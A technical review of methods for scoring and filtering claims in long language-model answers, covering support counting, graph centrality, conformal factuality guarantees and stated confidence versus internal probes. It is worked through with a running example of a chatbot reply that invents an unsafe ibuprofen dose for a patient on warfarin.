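A count of supporting answers ignores what else those answers contain. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, use that information too. Their program collects the distinct claims from several answers, draws a point for every claim and every answer, and links each claim to the answers that entail it. The number of links from a claim gives the support score again. Other measures of how central a point is give different scores, and the most successful in their tests was closeness, which depends on the number of steps from a point to all the others. Bouchard and colleagues scale it as

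closeness(c) = (m + 2(n − 1)) ÷ (sum of the distances from c to every other point),

for m answers and n claims. The top line is the smallest possible sum, with one step to each answer and two steps to each other claim.

In a graph with only the ten answers and claims A to D, claim A appears in every answer, so its closeness is 16/16, or 1. Claim C is one step from two answers and three steps from the other eight, through A. If its two answers also contain B and D, its distances add up to 32 and its closeness is 0.50. If they contain only A and C, then B and D are four steps away, the sum is 36 and the closeness is 0.44.

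A claim therefore scores higher when it appears alongside well-supported claims. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tended to lie further from the rest, and the finer scale separates claims that have the same number of supporters. But one wrong dose in an otherwise standard reply also scores somewhat higher because of the claims around it. The later *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of graph but scores a claim by the uncertainty of reaching it on a random walk along the links.

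### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A language model chooses each word based on what it has already written, so one false statement can shape everything after it. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama-3.3-70B wrote five short biographies of Byrne. One described an Irish architect with an invented firm, tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. The claim "is an Irish architect" still had a support score of 0.60, because three of the five biographies started from the same mistake. When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered architect once and civil engineer twice.

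Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ), combines support counting with questions of this kind. The model writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each one three times, without seeing the biography. It then estimates what percentage of those answers contradicts the claim or anything stated before it. The average for claim j, written xⱼ, feeds into a penalty for that claim and, with decreasing weight, for later ones:

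penalty for claim i = Σ xⱼ e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over claims 1 to i,

where λ sets how quickly the effect fades. A claim then counts as doubtful if few sampled answers support it or if its penalty is high. For Byrne's supposed profession, the model rated the three answers as 50%, 100% and 100% contradictory, an average of 83%. One of the invented awards averaged only 28%, since winning one award doesn't rule out another. Its low support score of 0.20 was the better warning.

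The group also tested whether the order of the claims matters. Comparing the new answers with later claims instead of earlier ones lowered AUROC on biographies for all six models, by 0.010 to 0.035. Passing the penalty forward mattered less. Without it, the average AUROC for four models on biographies fell from 0.856 to 0.849.

### What the scores cost

Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for how much computation most of these methods need. The table applies the formulas to the warfarin reply, with four claims and ten sampled answers, and extends them to claim matching and to the settings of Farquhar and colleagues. A call is one request for a language model to write something, excluding the request for the original reply. A comparison is one check of whether two texts agree.

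| Method | Calls | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Count supporting answers | 11 | 40 |
| Match claim to claim, four claims per answer | 21 | 160 |
| One question per claim, six answers | 29 | 20 |
| Six questions per claim, three answers each | 81 | up to 144 |
| Graph, about 12 distinct claims | 31 | 120 |

The differences in the number of comparisons grow with answer length. For an answer with about 25 claims, typical of the study, claim matching takes 6,250 comparisons, so Bouchard and colleagues left it out of their experiments. Support counting takes 250. On a single graphics processor, support counting took about 2.5 hours for a set of 400 or 500 questions, or roughly 20 seconds per answer, plus the time needed to write the samples. Using more than five sampled answers brought almost no improvement, so a clinic could stop at five and halve the comparison time. Support counting is a sensible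 default because it also did as well as the more elaborate scores in these tests, or nearly as well.

Comparisons take little compute only if a small model makes them. Fan and colleagues used the large model itself as judge, and checking support took about 136,000 tokens per topic, compared with 1,300 for writing the sampled answers. They estimate that IUQ uses 47% more tokens than the graph method, but their baseline includes checking every claim against Wikipedia, which a deployed chatbot would not do. Without that step, the increase calculated from their figures is 81%.

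### From claim scores to a decision

Suppose the clinic sends any reply that scores at least 0.6 and passes the rest to a pharmacist. The way the clinic combines the support scores above then determines what the patient reads.

| Rule | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all claims | 0.65 | Patient receives all four claims, including the dose |
| Minimum | 0.20 | Pharmacist checks the reply first |
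| Remove claims below 0.5, average the rest | 0.80 | Patient receives A, B and D |
| Remove claims below 0.7, average the rest | 0.90 | Patient receives A and B |

The average lets the dangerous dose through because the scores for A and B offset it. The minimum catches it, but would also send a 25-claim answer to the pharmacist because of one correct detail that the model seldom mentions. Removing claims that score below 0.5 gives the best reply here. A cut-off of 0.7 also deletes the advice to call the clinic, which makes the reply worse but raises its score.

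Bouchard and colleagues compared some of these rules by how closely the combined score followed the share of correct claims in each answer. Averaging did best overall, and using the minimum claim score instead lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But averaging is naturally suited to this test, because the share of correct claims is itself an average. The comparison doesn't show which rule is better at detecting an answer with one dangerous error, and Bouchard and colleagues suggest the minimum for high-risk uses.

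Deleting the less certain half of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies raised the proportion correct from 72% to about 90%. These figures imply that about 54% of the deleted claims were also correct. Deleting correct claims from a biography loses some trivia, but in medical advice it could remove a warning.

After the deletions, a language model rewrites the remaining claims as continuous text. Jiang and colleagues use claims from several sampled answers, so the final reply can contain more than the original. The basic procedure does not score the rewritten text. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the edited reply looks more confident and hides the doubts that led to the deletions. Their software therefore reports the original reply, the score of every claim and which claims it removed.

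The cut-off usually comes from labelled examples, and conformal prediction can choose it to meet a stated error rate. A cut-off for one kind of score may not suit another. For example, C scores 0.2 by support but up to 0.5 by closeness. Bouchard and colleagues report that cut-offs carry over much better between subjects. They tuned one for support scores on science and geography answers from Llama-4, applied it to biographies, and got an F1 of 0.812, compared with 0.840 for a cut-off tuned on biographies. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here appears to reward accepting correct claims.) This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 69% of the biography claims were correct, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of 0.81.

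### Where splitting goes wrong

All these scores depend on an accurate list of claims. Two members of Bouchard's team checked their lists by reading 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and the lists missed three claims. Another 13, almost one per answer, made no sense without the surrounding text. Farquhar and colleagues likewise agreed with every split in the biographies they used. These results are good, but both teams were checking their own systems on encyclopaedia topics such as people, mountains and chemical elements. Clinical and legal advice is harder to split because so much of it is conditional.

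Suppose a reply recommends paracetamol and gives the NHS limit on how much to take, and a splitter turns these into two claims. If all ten sampled answers recommend paracetamol but only four mention the limit, the claims score 1.0 and 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 deletes the limit. Both claims were correct, but the filter has made the advice less safe. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes claims can stand alone, which may not hold in practice.

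The number of claims also affects the average. Bouchard and colleagues gave their splitter an example that turns one statement about the astronaut Michael Collins into three overlapping claims: that Collins was the Command Module Pilot, that this was for Apollo 11, and that it was in 1969. If a splitter turned claim A into three versions in this way, each scoring 1.0, the average for the warfarin reply would rise from 0.65 to 0.77 and the minimum would stay at 0.2, although the patient would read the same reply.

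Very small claims cause a different problem for methods that ask questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so disagreement between the new answers doesn't indicate an error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" already contains the answer. The full sentence, which lists all five professions, leads to the better question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" In most of their tests, questions about whole sentences worked better than questions about single claims. Farquhar and colleagues also used larger claims, which often combined several small facts.

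The question for claim C, "How much ibuprofen a day is safe with warfarin?", has a related weakness. It assumes that some amount is safe, and a model that answers on that assumption may give a figure each time. "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" would avoid this, but the instructions rule out yes-or-no questions.

Splitting an answer into claims also loses track of which claims depend on others. Suppose a chatbot tells an injured worker that a three-year limit applies, that it started on the day of the accident, and that the worker therefore has until March to sue. If the sampled answers disagree about the starting date, a filter may delete that step and keep the deadline that depends on it. IUQ partly accounts for order, since doubt about the starting date would raise the penalty on the deadline. But it applies the same fading penalty to later claims whether or not they follow from the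 doubtful one.

### Advice, value judgements and omissions

Claim D has a support score of 0.6. Because it is an instruction, no answer can strictly entail it, so the judge instead checks whether an answer gives the same advice. The score therefore measures how often the chatbot recommends calling the clinic, not the probability that the recommendation is right.

The main experiments leave out subjective claims. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo label each claim true, false or subjective and kept only the true and false ones. Bouchard and colleagues also dropped subjective claims before evaluating their claim scores, because nobody can definitively mark them true or false. Their accuracy figures therefore don't cover most advice.

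The boundary is also hard to draw. Bouchard and colleagues told their classifier to look for evaluative words such as "better" and "important". It might well discard claim B, which calls paracetamol the "preferred" painkiller, even though the NHS page supports that claim. Yet their instructions for splitting an answer into claims give "Emory University has a strong athletics program" as an example of a fact.

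One solution is to rewrite advice as a statement about guidance. Claim D could become "The NHS tells people on warfarin to check with a doctor or pharmacist before taking any new medicine", which anyone can mark as true or false. A high score would then mean only that the guidance probably exists, and it might not suit this patient.

Omissions are harder still, because there is no claim to score. The original warfarin reply recommends paracetamol without giving the limit, yet claim B still scores 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' method of pooling claims from several answers could help. If seven of the ten sampled answers mention the limit, it enters the pool with a support score of 0.7, and the rewriting step can add it to the reply. But they measure how informative a reply is by counting its true claims, so the limit counts no more than any other correct detail. And if none of the ten answers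 mentions the limit, the patient won't learn about it from the reply, even if every claim scores 1.0.

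## Filtering claims to meet a stated error rate

The cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 in the last section were arbitrary. A clinic would rather choose an acceptable error rate, such as at most one reply in ten containing a false claim, and derive the cut-off from that. Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that does this by using labelled past cases, called the calibration set, to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate on similar new cases. The guarantee holds for any claim score, but filtering with a poor score leaves the patient with very little to read.

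### Split conformal prediction

Statisticians developed the procedure for ordinary prediction problems, such as choosing a label from a fixed list. Suppose a program sorts patients' messages into ten hospital departments and gives each department a probability. Its developers keep some labelled messages out of training, which is why the method is called "split", and record the probability the program gives to the correct department for each one. They pick a cut-off that most of those probabilities reach. For a new message, the program returns every department that reaches the cut-off, perhaps one for an easy message and four for a hard one. With the right cut-off, the returned set contains the correct department at least 90% of the time.

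Free-text answers have no such list because nobody can write down every possible reply about warfarin. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes removing detail from an answer instead. A less detailed answer is compatible with more possible truths, so it serves the same purpose as a larger set. For example, the answer that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky covers every farm and town in the state.

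Their method, conformal factuality, makes an answer vaguer by deleting its least certain claims. It has five steps:

1. Collect n questions like those the chatbot will face. The chatbot answers each one, and a program splits the answers into claims and scores every claim.
2. A grader marks each claim true or false.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none.
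4. Choose an error rate α. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest recorded value, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Each recorded value is the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim from its answer. Step 4 picks a cut-off high enough to do this for most of the answers.

Suppose the clinic has nine labelled cases, with recorded values 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The claims in the warfarin reply have the same support scores as before: 1.0 for A (bleeding risk), 0.8 for B (paracetamol), 0.2 for C (the invented dose) and 0.6 for D (call your clinic).

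| Error rate α | Position in the list | Threshold | Claims the patient reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9th | 0.7 | A, B |
| 0.2 | 8th | 0.6 | A, B |
| 0.3 | 7th | 0.5 | A, B, D |
| 0.8 | 2nd | 0.1 | A, B, C, D |

The filtered reply includes the advice to call the clinic only if the clinic tolerates errors in at least three out of ten replies, and includes the dangerous dose only if it tolerates errors in at least eight out of ten.

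With only eight labelled cases and α = 0.1, the filter removes every claim. The formula sets the threshold at the ⌈9 × 0.9⌉-th value, which is the ninth, but there are only eight, so the threshold has to be above every possible score. The clinic needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 9 for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

### Why the guarantee holds

For the proof, let q be the threshold, k its position in the sorted list, and S the highest score of any false claim in the new answer. S is unknown because nobody has checked which of the new answer's claims are false.

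- If S is no greater than q, every false claim in the answer scores q or less, so the filter removes it and all the kept claims are true.
- Now sort S together with the n recorded values. Exchangeability is the assumption that the new case and the calibration set could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. It makes S equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places, with ties settled at random.
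- If S lands in one of the first k places, it is no greater than q. This happens with probability k/(n + 1).
- Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, that probability is at least 1 − α.

With nine cases and α = 0.1, the filter can fail only if the new answer has the largest of the ten values, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening. When there are no ties, the probability of success exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so the threshold isn't much stricter than necessary. Mohri and Hashimoto's version keeps claims that score exactly at the threshold and adds a little random noise to prevent ties.

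The proof does not depend on how good the scores are. It would hold even if the scores were random numbers, but the filter would then have to delete nearly every claim to meet a strict target.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 biographies, 50 questions people had typed into Google and 50 mathematics problems. They scored each claim by how often it appeared in five further answers, much like the support counts in the last section. Averaged over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, the share of error-free answers was close to the target. About a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On the mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the steps raised the share of correct answers by around 15 percentage points.

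### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over all the questions the clinic receives. Suppose 80% of questions are about common drugs and 20% are about rare ones. If 95% of filtered replies about common drugs are free of false claims, but only 70% of those about rare drugs are, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds, even though 30% of replies about rare drugs contain a false claim, three times the stated error rate.

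The proved rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a clinic has only one. If no scores tie, a set of nine cases has a 13% chance of being so easy that fewer than 80% of later replies are error-free. With 99 cases, the true share of error-free replies is typically within about three percentage points of 90%.

A blank reply counts as correct because it contains no false claims. Suppose the filter blanks 85 of every 100 replies and leaves false claims in 10 of the other 15. It meets the 90% target, but two thirds of the replies that patients read contain an error.

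Exchangeability is easy to break. A clinic that calibrates in summer will get different questions in the flu season. If it switches to a new chatbot, the recorded values will still be from the old one.

The procedure also needs labelled answers for calibration, even though support counts can be computed without ground truth. The guarantee can be no better than those labels. If the grader in the example had missed the false claim that scored 0.7, and no other false claim in that answer scored above 0.6, the threshold at α = 0.1 would have dropped to 0.6. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers.

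They also counted subjective claims as correct, so advice such as claim D can never raise the threshold, however bad it is. The guarantee therefore covers the facts in a reply but not its recommendations. It also applies to the list of surviving claims, and extends to the text the patient reads only if the model that rewrites the list neither adds nor drops a claim.

### How much a system has to withhold

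A clinic that doesn't want to count blank replies as successes could set a limit on errors among the replies it sends. This has a downside, which Kotte (2026) calculates in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* for systems that either give a whole answer or abstain.

Let μ be the base error rate, meaning the share of answers that are wrong before any are withheld, and let p be the share the system gives. At most a fraction α of the given answers may be wrong, so they contribute no more than αp to the total. The withheld answers contribute at most 1 − p, which happens if every one of them is wrong. Therefore

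μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Rearranging gives p ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α), so the share withheld is

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte's hardest case was a set of real Google questions, which five open models got wrong 80.4% of the time on average. At α = 0.1, the system must withhold at least (0.804 − 0.1)/0.9, or 78.2%, of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 196 are right. The system can give all of those and about 22 wrong ones before more than 10% of the answers it gives are wrong, so it must withhold the other 782. Kotte marked answers by exact text match, so the 80.4% probably includes some correct answers that were worded differently.

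This bound assumes that the system withholds only wrong answers, so no score or calibration set size can beat it. Real scores rank some right answers below wrong ones, so the system has to withhold more. If the score carries no information, the answers given are wrong as often as those withheld, and the only safe policy is to give none. Across 716 combinations of model, question set, score and target, Kotte could certify no more than 80 at strict targets.

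Claim filtering avoids the bound by removing part of an answer and counting blank answers as correct, but it has a simpler limit. If a share μ of answers contain an error and at most α may still contain one after filtering, the filter has to change at least μ − α of the answers. About three quarters of GPT-4's biographies contained an error, so at α = 0.2 the filter had to edit at least 55% of them. A system that could only give or withhold whole biographies, with errors in at most 20% of those it gave, would have had to withhold at least 69% of all the biographies.

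### Different thresholds for different questions

A simple way to correct the imbalance between common and rare drugs is to calibrate each group separately. Each group then needs its own labelled cases, at least nine for α = 0.1, and the number of groups grows quickly if the clinic separates patients by drug, age and condition. A guarantee for each individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

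Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replace the single threshold with a function g(x) of the question's features, such as its topic. They fit g to the recorded values S with a lopsided penalty:

penalty = (1 − α) × (S − g) if S is above g, and α × (g − S) if S is below it.

At α = 0.1, the penalty for a threshold that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. The best fit therefore lies above about 90% of the recorded values. If the features include a marker for each group, the same is true within every group, even when groups overlap. The fit must also account for the new case, whose value is unknown. A small random adjustment then makes the guarantee exact.

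Cherian and colleagues tested this on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages, grouped by how often each page was viewed. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the person's popularity. With the fitted function, it stayed close to the target in every group, because the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. However, a biography counted as correct with up to three false claims, because the claim scores were too weak to give a useful guarantee of no false claims. The researchers suggest this tolerance for tasks where errors do little harm, such as holiday recommendations, so it would not suit advice on warfarin.

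The service can instead fix how much of each answer to keep and let the stated probability vary from answer to answer. Two biographies might each keep 80% of their claims, one with a stated 85% chance of meeting the standard and the other with a stated 55% chance. The guarantee is then that the stated probabilities are calibrated. For example, of the answers with stated probabilities between 70% and 80%, a share within that same range meets the standard. A patient would see that a reply is doubtful but would still have to decide what to do about it.

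Both methods need somebody to choose the features. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, instead learn the adjustment from an embedding of the question. Here a high score means doubt. A small neural network predicts a safe cut-off τ(x) for each question x, and the filter keeps a claim c if

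s(c)/τ(x) ≤ q,

where s(c) is the claim's uncertainty score and q comes from a separate part of the calibration set. A poor prediction makes the filter less even across topics, but the average guarantee survives.

The tests covered eight kinds of topic, with a target of 80% of answers free of false claims. For Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, a single threshold left 88% of answers about films free of false claims, but only 65% of those about artworks. The adaptive version brought all eight kinds to between 78% and 81%.

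Both versions still removed about 81% of the correct claims, and the adaptive one left fewer than five claims per answer on average. Varying the threshold by topic spreads errors more evenly across topics, but it can't separate true claims from false ones with the same score. On this model, the best of the six claim scores was only modestly better than random numbers at identifying false claims.

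### Better scores and a different rule

In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed both the scores and how the filter uses them. They scored each claim with a weighted average of three large open models' estimates of how likely it was to be true. The models often differed in which false claims they rejected, so one could catch a false claim that another missed.

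Their filter sorts the claims from most to least certain, multiplies the scores down the list and stops when the product falls below the threshold. In the warfarin reply, the running products are 1.0 after A, 0.80 after B, 0.48 after D and about 0.10 after C. If the scores were true probabilities and the claims independent, each product would be the chance that every claim kept so far is correct. The product therefore suits the target better than a fixed cut-off on individual scores. A cut-off of 0.7 would keep twenty claims scored at 0.8, although under the same assumptions the chance that all twenty are true would be about 1%.

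In practice, the scores aren't true probabilities, so the threshold still comes from labelled cases. The value recorded for each calibration answer is essentially the product of the scores down to and including the first false claim. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. Noh and colleagues apply it within groups of questions.

The table gives the share of claims that survived in GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies when no false claims were allowed.

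| Target | Single threshold | Conditional threshold | Several models and running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

All three methods came within about two percentage points of their targets. The middle column shows Cherian and colleagues' method with a fixed error rate. When Noh and colleagues let that method vary its error rate, it kept 26% of the claims, but only 72% of the biographies were free of errors. In the same comparison, Noh and colleagues' own method kept 28% of the claims, and 90% of the biographies were free of errors.

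The 2% in the first column seems hard to reconcile with Mohri and Hashimoto, who kept about half the claims at the same target. They used GPT-4, a stronger model, and labelled a small set of answers by hand, while an automatic checker labelled the larger set of GPT-3.5 biographies. The scores may also have differed. Whatever the reason, the same guarantee can leave a readable paragraph or almost nothing, and a clinic can't tell which until it tries the filter on its own questions.

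### Claims that depend on each other

A filter that evaluates claims one at a time can delete a reasoning step and keep the conclusion that depends on it, as with the injured worker's deadline.

To prevent this, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, use a stricter definition of a correct answer, in which every claim must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims kept before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims rely on which. As the filter's standard is lowered, a claim is added only after every claim it relies on. For each calibration answer, the method records the level of risk at which the set of kept claims first fails the definition.

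The guarantee holds even if the graph is wrong, provided the grader judges the resulting sets of claims directly. A bad graph only makes the filter delete more than it should. On competition mathematics problems, the method produced sound answers 90% of the time while keeping close to 80% of the steps. The original method missed its target under this stricter definition. Deleting unsupported steps after ordinary filtering also produced sound answers, but it overshot the target and so removed more steps than necessary.

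In a further test, the model had to complete its own filtered solutions. Its error rate was 28% on the original problems. At α = 0.1, it fell to about 11% when the filter kept the reasoning connected and to about 17% when it did not.

The approach failed completely on biographies. The graphs made no sense and contained loops, because a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their profession or the other way round. Working out a limitation period is more like a proof, because the deadline follows from the accident date and the rule together. Under this approach, deleting either one would also remove the deadline.

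In medical advice, a condition often depends on the recommendation it qualifies, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the condition. The filter can therefore still delete a daily limit on paracetamol and keep the recommendation to take it. Treating the two as one claim would solve this, but the filter would then delete the recommendation whenever the limit is in doubt.

### Rejecting whole answers

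Deleting claims can also leave an answer that is correct but useless. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) proposes filtering whole answers instead of deleting claims from them. The method draws 20 answers to each question, multiplies the claim scores within each answer, and discards every answer whose product is below the threshold. It then picks at random from the remaining answers and a ready-made refusal, which always counts as correct.

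The refusal starts with a weight of 0.1, and the 20 answers share the other 0.9. If a share r of the answers survives, then

chance of refusing = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9r).

When all 20 survive, the system refuses 10% of the time. This rises to 31% when five survive and to 69% when only one does, and if none survives the refusal is certain. (The name comes from statistics, where a "posterior" is a set of probabilities revised after new information, here the information that an answer passed.)

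Setting the threshold is harder than before because a stricter threshold can discard a correct answer and keep a wrong one, raising the chance of a wrong answer on that question. For each candidate threshold, the procedure finds each calibration question's highest chance of a wrong answer at that threshold or any stricter one. It averages these figures over the calibration set, with a small allowance for the new question, and chooses the lowest threshold whose result is at most α. All 20 answers to each calibration question need labels, which comes to more than 12,000 labelled answers for about 630 biographies. The group used GPT-5.4 to grade them.

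The group compared its sampler with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama-3.3-70B to write the answers. Both methods met their targets on biographies. When the sampler gave a biography, it contained more claims than the filter's, and GPT-5.4 rated it as more complete and helpful at strict targets. With refusals included, however, the filter's biographies had the better average rating. This is because the filter removes claims from every biography, while the sampler leaves easy ones whole and refuses hard ones.

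When the sampler did give a biography, it was also slightly less likely to be entirely true. Refusals count towards the target, so the system can meet it with a higher error rate among the answers people read. The sampler compared better on mathematics. Once the target reached 60%, filtering left many solutions without a final answer, and the sampler left fewer. A patient could prefer either a refusal or a trimmed reply. A refusal sends them to a pharmacist, which may be safer, but a trimmed reply gives them some information the same night.

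### When the questions change

None of these repairs restores the guarantee if new questions differ from the calibration set. Kotte applied thresholds from one question set to another in 16 cases where the base error rate exceeded the target, and the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of them.

A correction is possible when the clinic can see the new questions, even without knowing the right answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, turn both old and new questions into embeddings and train a classifier to tell them apart. An old question that the classifier mistakes for a new one gets a high weight, and one that it easily recognises as old gets a low weight. The threshold is the smallest recorded value at which the weights of the cases so far reach

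(1 − α) × (sum of all weights + λ),

where λ stands in for the unknown new case and is normally set to the largest weight. If every weight is 1, this gives the usual rule.

Suppose the clinic's new questions resemble its two hardest calibration cases, with values 0.6 and 0.7. Those two get a weight of 3 and the other seven get a weight of 1. With λ = 3 the total is 16, and at α = 0.3 the threshold is the value at which the cumulative weight reaches 11.2. The cumulative weight is 7 at 0.5, 10 at 0.6 and 13 at 0.7, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the filter removes claim D from the patient's answer again. At α = 0.1 the target is 14.4, but the nine weights sum to only 13, so the filter deletes every claim because the clinic has too few relevant cases for such a strict guarantee.

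Lin and colleagues report more reliable coverage than the standard method on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions rather than long answers. Noh and colleagues tried a similar correction for long medical answers, calibrating on easy questions and testing on hard ones. At an 80% target, the correction raised coverage in the worst group from 65% to 84% but left another group at 75%.

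Reweighting accounts for changes in which questions people ask. It can't account for new guidance that reverses the advice on a drug, because the old labels would still mark the old advice as correct. The clinic would need to label answers again under the new guidance.

### Returning several answers

Other methods stay closer to the original idea of conformal prediction and return a set of whole answers. At least one answer in the set should be acceptable, but the rest may be wrong, whereas a filtered reply should contain no false claims. For the warfarin question, a set could consist of "No, it raises the risk of bleeding" and "Up to 1,200 mg a day is safe". This set would meet the guarantee, but the patient would still have to guess which answer to follow. A pharmacist could make better use of it as a list of possibilities to check.

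Sets also have a failure that filtering doesn't. A filter can always delete everything, but a set drawn from the model's own answers can't contain an acceptable one if the model never produced any. Earlier methods often assumed that repeated sampling would turn up at least one. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, measure how often it doesn't. For each of n calibration questions, they draw a fixed number of answers and check whether any is acceptable. The lowest achievable risk is

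α_min = (number of questions with no acceptable answer)/(n + 1).

Suppose a clinic has n = 99 calibration questions, and for 12 of them all the sampled answers are bad. The lowest error rate it could guarantee is 12%, so it cannot promise 10% even if it shows every answer the model wrote. The rule for choosing which answers to include adds 1/(n + 1), or one percentage point, for the unknown new case, so in practice the clinic would have to accept an error rate of at least 13%.

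The clinic could draw more answers per question in the hope that one is acceptable, but that won't help with errors the model repeats every time. For those, it has to accept a higher error rate or let the system abstain.

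## Asking the model for its confidence, or reading it from inside the model

Generating extra answers takes time and doesn't help when every answer contains the same mistake. Several faster methods score a single answer, either by asking the model how sure it is or by reading the numbers it computes as it writes.

### Four ways to score one answer

Claim C was the invented statement that 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day is safe with warfarin. The simplest method is to ask the chatbot how confident it is in this claim. Its reply, perhaps "90%", is its stated confidence. This method can be used with any chatbot, including commercial ones that only output text.

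A second method, P(true), is to show the model its own claim and ask whether the claim is true. The score is the probability the model gives to "True" as its next word. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method in 2022.

The program can also use the token probabilities of the claim itself, usually averaged over its length. These probabilities depend on wording as well as on facts. If the model always gives the same dose but is equally likely to write "a day", "per day" or "daily", each wording can have a probability of at most a third.

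The last method is a probe. While writing, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in the small Gemma-2-2b. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the list, w and b are values fitted to labelled examples, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. A probe therefore needs access to the inside of a model and answers that somebody has already marked.

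### What stated confidence predicts

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) casts doubt on the usual reading of stated confidence as a measure of whether an answer is right. Models answered a question and rated their confidence without being told about the next step. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which sent the answer to an imaginary user, or to abstain with "I don't know". The same rating could then be compared with both whether the answer was right and whether the model stood by it.

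The study covered four models that answer directly, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, and four that reason first, including Kimi K2 and Gemini Flash 3. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. In the models that answer directly, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68. The probability of the chosen option's letter separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and on average it predicted commitment about as well as correctness.

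Stated confidence could predict commitment better than correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model commits whenever its rating is at least 70, for example, the rating predicts commitment perfectly but correctness imperfectly. To test for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the letter probabilities could explain. In models that answer directly, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is chance. The test is less convincing for reasoning models, because their letter probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence for an answer, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than those probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

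Probes on Gemma 4 gave similar results. Right after the model had answered, and before it was given the choice to commit or abstain, a probe predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached 0.66.

Stated confidence still carries some information about whether an answer is right. On every question set, every model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points for models that answer directly and by 5 to 26 for those that reason. If the chatbot puts "90%" beside the warfarin patient's dose, that is weak evidence that the dose is safe and stronger evidence that the chatbot would send the same sentence again.

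A model's stated confidence can help decide which answers to withhold, even if it is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short questions about obscure facts. GPT-5 mini answered nearly all of them and got 53% of its answers wrong. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence cut the error rate to 32%.

The group also stated payoffs in the prompt, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering is then worthwhile when the chance of being right, p, is above 70%, because p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4. At the same share of questions answered, stating payoffs did slightly worse than the simple confidence cut-off for GPT-5 mini (36% wrong) and better for the other two models. Payoffs at least make the trade-off explicit, whereas Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions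 when the prompt merely told the model it could say "I don't know" if uncertain.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward should be a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average reward when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

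The squared error behind the Brier score is such a rule. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

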